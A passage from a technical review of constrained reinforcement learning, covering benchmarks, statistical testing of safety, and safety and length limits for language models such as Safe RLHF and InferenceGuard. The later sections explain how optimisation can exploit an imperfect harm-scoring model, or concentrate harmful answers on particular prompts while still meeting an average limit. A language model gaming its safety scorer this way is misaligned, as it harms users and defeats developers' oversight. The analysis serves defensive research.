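The results for Sauté also conflict. *ProSh* (2025) describes PPO with Sauté as the only algorithm in its comparison that was safe during training in most cases, but in Tomilin and colleagues' tests it exceeded the limit on three-quarters of the tasks. The tasks and implementations differed, and one possible cause is that the penalty was too small for Tomilin and colleagues' tasks.

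A benchmark can also favour one form of limit. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Safety-Gymnasium assumes a budget on expected total cost. The paper's own method uses costs per step, so it converts a budget d into d(1 − γ) per step. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 25 becomes 0.25 per step, but spreading 25 evenly over 1,000 steps gives 0.025 per step. Engineers should therefore give most weight to benchmarks whose limit has the same form as their own.

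Most of these agents observe positions and distances directly. When Tomilin and colleagues trained agents on camera images instead, no method learned a useful policy on five of the eight tasks, not even PPO without a limit. On the other three, rewards fell and the limit became harder to meet.

### Violations during training

A method can end within the limit after breaking it for most of training. Tomilin and colleagues measure this by averaging the excess cost across training and dividing by the limit. If the cost is 50 for half of training and 20 for the rest, with a limit of 25, the score is 0.5. On a task that limits a humanoid robot's speed, all four methods they compared ended within the limit, but only FOCOPS had stayed within it throughout. P3O learned fastest on average and had the most violation on seven of the eight tasks. The PID multiplier had less violation than the plain one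 on every task where either broke the limit, which agrees with Stooke and colleagues' results.

An OmniSafe case study also found smaller extremes with PID control and with Sauté than with the plain multiplier. However, it describes P3O as relatively conservative, while Tomilin and colleagues found the opposite. The case study also discards data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which could remove the episodes that would matter most on a real machine.

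None of these methods is suitable for learning from scratch where a violation causes real damage. One alternative is to use a safety filter from the first step. Yun and colleagues' guarantee holds for any policy behind the filter, including an untrained one, as long as the model is correct and the system starts in a state from which the backup policy can keep it safe. Filters that have to learn their model can't offer this guarantee from the first step. In GUARD, the safety layer and a related method ran without any constraint for the first third of training to collect the data they needed.

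Another option is to start with a cautious policy that already works. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) trains such a policy in advance, for example by applying a primal-dual method to recorded data, then improves it on the real system. On real hardware, the agent roughly doubled the initial policy's reward and met the constraint throughout. The paper also reports the largest total cost at any point in training, which is more useful here than the final average.

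### From the limit to a family of methods

The choice of method depends first on the form of the limit, then on whether a reliable model or backup controller exists and whether the agent can measure its cost while operating.

| Limit | Model or other knowledge | Cost measurable in operation | Methods to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| In every state | Model and safe backup | Yes | Barrier filter or shield |
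| In every state | None | Either | Reachability or multiplier network, without a guarantee |
| Hard total | Cost of each action known in advance | Yes | Mask on the remaining budget |
| Hard total | None | Yes | Remaining budget in the state, with a penalty |
| Hard total | None | No | Tail limit with a margin, and a policy that doesn't need the running total |
| Rare large losses | None | Yes | CVaR or chance constraint with a running total |
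| Long-run average | None | Yes | Policy that observes its multiplier |
| Average | None | No | PPO-Lagrangian, PID multiplier or CPO |

The second and fifth rows are the weakest. If a single violation could injure someone and there is no model or safe backup, it is better to change the task, for instance by lowering the robot's top speed until a simple emergency stop is enough.

Many systems have several kinds of limit and need to combine methods. A delivery drone has to keep its distance from people at every moment, finish each flight on one battery charge and keep its average noise below an agreed level. A shield can enforce the distance, the state can include the remaining charge, and a multiplier can penalize the noise. The engineer should use all three during training, since a policy trained without the shield may perform badly once the shield is added.

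A hard limit on the total can also be converted into a limit on each step. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) does this with a simple rule that divides the remaining budget by the remaining steps. In the ten-step example with a budget of 4, the rule allows 0.4 at first, which forbids A. The allowance reaches 1 only when four steps remain, and the agent then plays A four times and earns the full 4. In a task where early actions are worth more, the same rule would make the agent miss the best opportunities.

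### Testing the policy that will run

A test should cover the whole system as it will operate:

1. Freeze everything that affects behaviour: the weights, the exploration noise, the filter and any rule that updates a multiplier. Averages over training are no substitute.
2. Run the system on new episodes that played no part in training or in choosing among policies, with starting conditions drawn as they will occur in use.
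3. Report the average cost with its uncertainty, the 95th and 99th percentiles, the largest cost and the share of episodes above the limit. Sauté RL's results showed how much an average can hide.
4. If there is a shield, record how often it intervenes, and test the policy without it in simulation.
5. Repeat the training with several seeds and several limits.
6. Repeat the test under changed conditions.

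**How many episodes.** Suppose 500 independent episodes pass without a violation. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006.

If an agent completes 500 test episodes without a violation, its true violation rate could still be about 0.6% at 95% confidence, or six violations a day for a system that runs 1,000 daily episodes. A single violation in those 500 episodes raises the upper bound to about 0.9%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% at the same confidence level takes 2,995 episodes without a violation.

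The calculation assumes that the policy was chosen before the test. A policy with a true rate of 0.6% has a 5% chance of passing. If an engineer tests ten such policies and keeps any that pass, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A policy selected this way therefore needs a new test. The calculation also assumes that episodes are independent. Episodes that share the same weather or starting position are not, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent episodes.

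By a similar rule, the largest cost in 59 episodes is at least the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. The 99th percentile requires 299 episodes. For a limit on the average cost, the margin needed below the limit depends on how much the cost varies between episodes. In the ten-step example, the random policy's average cost over 500 episodes has a standard error of 0.07, so the measured average must be below about 3.89 to show with 95% confidence that the true average is below 4. A policy trained to meet its limit exactly will usually fail such a test, which is another reason to train with a slightly stricter limit.

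Testing a method requires training it several times with different random seeds, because test episodes measure only one trained policy. In the drone test above, the 95% interval for the typical share of safe episodes per training run with a multiplier was 19% to 100%, so one good run is weak evidence that the next will be good. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval for a final score was about ±90% of the average with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On most tasks, using more than five seeds narrowed the interval only slightly. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, which can happen when three seeds agree by chance.

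They also trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lowered the reward much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 raised it. This fits the earlier argument that the graph of best reward against limit is concave, and it means that a result at one limit doesn't carry over to a stricter one. Spoor and colleagues' advice to pick limits from both the steep and flat parts of the frontier applies here.

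**Changed conditions.** Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used eight algorithms to train policies for managing simulated diabetes. Policies that met their constraints in training often broke them on new patients. A shield with a learned model, added only at test time, increased the time blood sugar spent in the target range by 13–14% for strong baselines such as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO.

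Tomashevskiy varied traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise in a simulated motorway merge. An agent without constraints averaged 165 violations, one with fixed constraints 4.8, and one that adjusted its constraints to current and predicted traffic 1.6. Their rewards were 178, 119 and 110, respectively. Most of the reduction in violations came from having constraints at all. The adaptive agent also read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, which a real car can't do.

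The adaptive agent's guarantee also requires that a safe action or a workable fallback always exists. Tests under changed conditions should therefore include situations where the filter finds no permitted action, such as a blocked lane with a car close behind, and record how the system responds.

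## Applying the methods to language models

Text generation fits the CMDP framework because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy. An episode is one response, or a longer task in which the model also calls outside tools. Developers may want to limit harmful content, tokens or tool calls. A program can count tokens and calls exactly, but estimating harm requires a second trained model, which makes mistakes.

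### Safe RLHF

Developers often train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A single score works poorly when a response is both helpful and harmful, such as a thorough answer to a question about becoming a serial killer. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) instead treated harm as a constrained cost. They describe their work as the first to combine RLHF with safe reinforcement learning.

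The annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm such as privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model learns from both the harmlessness rankings and the safe or unsafe labels, so that harmful responses score above zero and harmless ones below. The labels are needed because rankings alone would not set a zero point, and without one a limit on the score would have no clear meaning.

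The language model then maximises expected reward with its expected cost at most d, a form that *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also uses. (Dai and colleagues write d with the opposite sign.) Training follows the usual PPO loop, including the division by 1 + λ, but updates the logarithm of the multiplier:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(C − d).

This keeps λ positive without capping it, but λ rises slowly once it is small. With α = 0.04 and an excess cost of 2, one update raises λ from 1 to 1.083, but from 0.1 to only 0.1008.

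RLHF also penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point. Dai and colleagues put half of this penalty in the reward and half in the cost. After the division by 1 + λ, the penalty has the same weight at every λ, so changing the weight on harm doesn't strengthen or weaken the penalty for drifting.

They applied the whole procedure three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, with a cost limit of 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. By human labels, the share of harmful responses on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human ratings also rose by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which means people would prefer the final model's response to Alpaca-7B's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

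These figures measure the whole procedure, which also included new preference data in every round and, from the second round, prompts written to provoke harmful answers. A separate test compared the adaptive multiplier with seven fixed ones between 0.01 and 100. None matched it on both helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by GPT-4. But the test included no fixed value between 2 and 5, so a better one may lie in that range.

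Later papers change parts of this method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same multiplier update to models that also take images. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) builds on direct preference optimization, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its method trains two models instead of three to save memory, and the paper bounds both the lost reward and the constraint violation. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses optimistic updates, like those in OPG-PD, to damp the oscillation between policy and multiplier.

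### Limits on reasoning length

Models that reason before answering often write far more than they need to. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) limits the average response length to B tokens. It trains the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the others, so it needs no value network.

The standard Lagrangian subtracts λ(L − B)/B from the reward for a response of L tokens. In the reported tests, this drove the model towards extremely short answers. GRPO may contribute to this because it divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. If every answer in a group is correct, the scores differ only in the length penalty, so λ cancels out and even a tiny λ favours the shortest answer as strongly as a large one.

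LACONIC charges only for tokens beyond the budget:

λ × max((L − B)/B, 0).

The multiplier still follows the plain rule, using the average length. Its ceiling is B/(L_max − B), where L_max is the maximum response length allowed in training. Below this ceiling, a correct answer of any length always scores higher than a wrong one.

The ceiling on λ protects accuracy but can let the model exceed the limit. Suppose every problem takes 3,000 tokens to solve, B is 2,000 and L_max is 4,000. The ceiling is then 1, and a correct answer scores at least 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while a short wrong answer scores 0. The model therefore scores highest by continuing to write 3,000 tokens, 50% over budget, and λ stays at the ceiling.

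Liu and colleagues prove that, if training settles on a policy within the limit, penalizing only the excess lowers accuracy by at most B/L_max. With these values, which are close to those of their main experiment, the bound is 50 percentage points. That is too loose to show that accuracy is preserved, so the evidence for that comes from the tests. The table shows DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, before and after training with a budget of 2,000 tokens.

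| Mathematics benchmark | Accuracy before | Tokens before | Accuracy after | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.8% | 8,140 | 34.8% | 3,976 |
| MATH | 85.9% | 3,019 | 85.6% | 1,556 |
| Minerva | 27.6% | 4,134 | 31.8% | 1,869 |
| OlympiadBench | 51.9% | 5,410 | 49.0% | 2,448 |
| Average | 51.1% | 5,176 | 50.3% | 2,462 |

The model kept nearly all its accuracy with 52% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy was higher than that of the other length-control methods compared. But GRPO without a length penalty also cut the average response to 3,484 tokens, probably because training capped responses at about 4,000. The length penalty accounts for the rest of the reduction.

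On AIME, the benchmark of the four where length was hardest to limit, responses averaged twice the budget. Liu and colleagues chose to limit the average, which permits this, so that hard problems could use more tokens. The overall average also exceeded 2,000 tokens, because the limit applied to the training problems, where responses were capped at far fewer tokens than the 32,000 allowed in testing. An operator who pays for tokens should therefore measure length on the prompts that users send.

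*Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) reverses the problem, minimizing the length of reasoning while keeping performance above a set level. This suits developers who know what accuracy a product needs but not how many tokens that takes. *CLAUSE* (2025), a system that answers questions by searching a graph of facts, has separate multipliers for the size of the searched graph, the number of interaction steps and the number of tokens. Each multiplier measures the rate at which accuracy would rise if the corresponding limit were loosened slightly.

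### Budgets the agent can read

Language models can receive their remaining budget as text. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) wrote the total and remaining budget into every observation. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent completes requests by writing code that uses simulated apps, and on a text-based grid world. Each model had one kind of budget (tokens, calls to the apps or turns), but the amount varied between episodes.

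With 36 turns, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model solved only 37% of tasks within budget, and the smaller one 19%, even though both were told their budget. Training that penalised models for exceeding it raised success within budget, including at budgets not used in training and on ASTRA, a separate benchmark of personal-assistant tasks.

A single multiplier for all budgets would let the agent overspend when its budget is tight and compensate when it is generous. Lamb and colleagues therefore learn a separate price for each budget used in training. They compared ten budget-aware methods by how far each fell short of the best one at each budget, averaged over eight experiments:

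| Method | Treatment of overspending | Average shortfall in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dual | Learned price on overspending, plus a penalty for its size | 2.9 |
| Gate | No reward | 3.3 |
| Gate-Neg | Reward of −1 | 6.0 |
| Rate | Learned price on overspending only | 7.5 |
| Trunc | Stops the episode at the limit | 7.6 |

A learned Lagrange multiplier alone did worse than withholding the reward. This may be partly because the multiplier was capped at 1, so a success over budget never scored below a failure within budget. Gate-Neg generally stayed within budget most often, but it solved somewhat fewer tasks. Each setting used a single random seed, so the small difference between Dual and Gate could be due to chance.

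*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) considers an agent with a fixed amount of money to spend on tools. The reward is the same as Gate's, but the paper calls training on it impractical, because tools and their prices change between tasks and an agent can fill in a tool's inputs in too many ways. Its agent instead plans at run time with a learned model of the tools. Lamb and colleagues show that such training can work when the kind of cost stays fixed, but they don't test changing prices.

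No method kept every agent within every budget. When an agent must stay within its budget, the surrounding software can count tokens or calls and stop the agent at the limit, much as the mask blocks actions that would exceed the budget. Training then determines how much the agent achieves before the software stops it.

### A safety budget during generation

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses Sauté RL's remaining budget to guide a language model without changing the model's weights. Its method, InferenceGuard, adds the remaining safety budget z to the state, alongside the prompt and the text so far. It keeps Sauté RL's rule for updating z and its large penalty for exceeding the budget.

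InferenceGuard then searches for a good response:

1. Sample 128 continuations of 32 tokens each from the unmodified model.
2. Penalise any continuation that has used up its budget, and score the others for helpfulness.
3. If every continuation fails, sample again, blocking the tokens that failed at the same positions.
4. Keep the best quarter and extend them in the same way until the responses are complete. Return the best one.

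A critic can help with the second step when costs are known only for complete responses. This network, with about 0.7 billion parameters, takes the language model's internal state and z as input and predicts whether the finished response will stay within budget and how helpful it will be.

As with Sauté RL, if the penalty for exceeding the budget is infinite, an optimal policy with a finite expected score stays within budget with probability one. Such a policy exists only if the model can answer within budget. The proof also assumes that costs are never negative and that the internal state contains everything needed to predict cost and later text.

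The theorem covers this ideal policy but not InferenceGuard's search, which uses a finite penalty, an imperfect critic and a limited number of samples. If the last attempt also fails, the search continues with the failed candidates. An operator could return a fixed refusal instead, if the refusal itself scores as safe. The assumption about costs also needs care, because the cost model from Safe RLHF gives harmless text negative scores. Unless the software clips these scores at zero, harmless passages would increase the remaining budget.

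Ji and colleagues tested the method on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with 3,400 test examples, with a budget of 10. The base models were Alpaca-7B and Beaver-v3, the final model from Safe RLHF. The table compares searches with 128 samples. The fixed-multiplier search uses λ = 5.

| Model and method | Within budget | Average cost | Average reward | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
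| Alpaca, no search | 29.5% | 1.33 | 6.15 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca, beam search with fixed price | 50.2% | −1.02 | 6.58 | 32 |
| Alpaca, beam search with budget | 58.9% | 0.64 | 8.29 | 39 |
| Alpaca, InferenceGuard | 88.1% | −0.63 | 7.08 | 65 |
| Alpaca, InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | −1.01 | 6.81 | 71 |
| Beaver, no search | 75.9% | −2.89 | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Beaver, beam search with fixed price | 87.4% | −4.21 | 8.63 | 64 |
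| Beaver, beam search with budget | 97.4% | −2.94 | 10.31 | 39 |
| Beaver, InferenceGuard with critic | 100% | −2.94 | 10.27 | 39 |

On Alpaca, most of the improvement over beam search with a budget seems to come from the retries, since the critic added only three percentage points. The comparison with Lagrangian methods is weaker, because their multiplier stayed fixed instead of adapting to the limit. The search also made responses over 30 times slower. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, to future work.

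*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also leaves the model's weights unchanged, but steers generation with a Lagrangian trade-off between reward and cost.

### When the cost model is wrong

Both Safe RLHF and InferenceGuard limit the score from a cost model, so harm that the cost model misses doesn't count towards the limit. In Safe RLHF, the cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test responses as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only 84.5% and 85.9% in the next two. The drop shows that accuracy on one round's data doesn't reliably predict accuracy on the next round's. It doesn't prove that the language model had learned to produce harmful text that the cost model scored as safe, because the later data included prompts designed to elicit harmful responses.

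Searching over many responses makes such errors more likely to affect the output. Suppose the cost model passes 14% of harmful responses, and a search considers ten harmful candidates. If the errors were independent, at least one candidate would pass 78% of the time. The search then picks whichever passing response looks most helpful, which may well be a harmful one. Errors on similar responses tend to coincide, so the true figure could be lower, but a larger search still gives the cost model more chances to fail.

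InferenceGuard's safety rates can't reveal this problem, because the same cost model guided the search and scored the results. The 100% rate for Beaver means that the search always satisfied the cost model, but responses can do that and still be poor. When the cost model guided ARGS, a baseline that picks one token at a time, 98.4% of its responses from Beaver stayed within budget, but their average reward was 0.01 and the printed examples are barely coherent.

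Exact counts have a milder version of the problem. Lamb and colleagues' agents made more calls per turn when turns were tightly limited, about 1.9 with a limit of 10 turns and 1.5 to 1.6 with a limit of 32. Their prompt encouraged this, and it is a sensible way to save turns. But a limit on turns doesn't control the bill for calls, if that is the operator's real concern.

Dai and colleagues partly addressed errors in the cost model in two ways. In each round, they collected new labels on the latest model's responses, including successful attacks, and retrained the cost model on them. They also had people judge the final responses, so the 2.45% harmful rate doesn't depend on the cost model. They recommend additional checks before and after generation. A stricter limit helps with small errors in the cost model's scores, but not with a kind of harm it consistently rates as safe.

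### Failures that an average hides

Even with a perfect cost model, a limit on average cost can allow some very harmful responses. Dai and colleagues first applied their constraint to every response to every prompt, then replaced it with an average because the original was hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. Under their later limit of −3, a model could have a cost of −4 on 95% of prompts and +16 on the other 5%. Its average cost would be exactly −3, so it would meet the limit even though one response in twenty would be very harmful.

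Optimisation can also concentrate the failures on certain kinds of prompt. In the earlier coin-toss example, the best policy used its whole allowance in the runs where A earned most. Similarly, a language model earns the most reward by giving harmful answers to the prompts where they look most helpful. If the limit allows 2% of responses to be harmful, the model could fail on every prompt about one crime and on nothing else.

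InferenceGuard's results show how little an average can say about individual responses. On Alpaca, beam search with a fixed price and InferenceGuard with a critic had almost the same average cost, −1.02 and −1.01, but 50% of responses stayed within budget in the first case and 91% in the second. (The average is evidently on a different scale from the budget of 10.)

InferenceGuard sets a budget for each response instead of limiting only the expected cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes two other approaches, which change the training constraint. HC-RLHF, from 2025, replaces the expected-cost limit with a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD, from 2026, constrains the whole distribution of costs. All three methods still rely on the cost model's scores.

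A developer can also set a separate limit for each group of prompts, as Lamb and colleagues did for each budget. Safe RLHF's 14 categories of harm are natural groups, each with its own multiplier. Separate limits prevent good results in one category from offsetting failures in another, but they require more testing. If each category needs the 2,995 failure-free tests calculated earlier for a rate below 0.1%, all 14 would need about 42,000 responses, ideally with people checking the labels.
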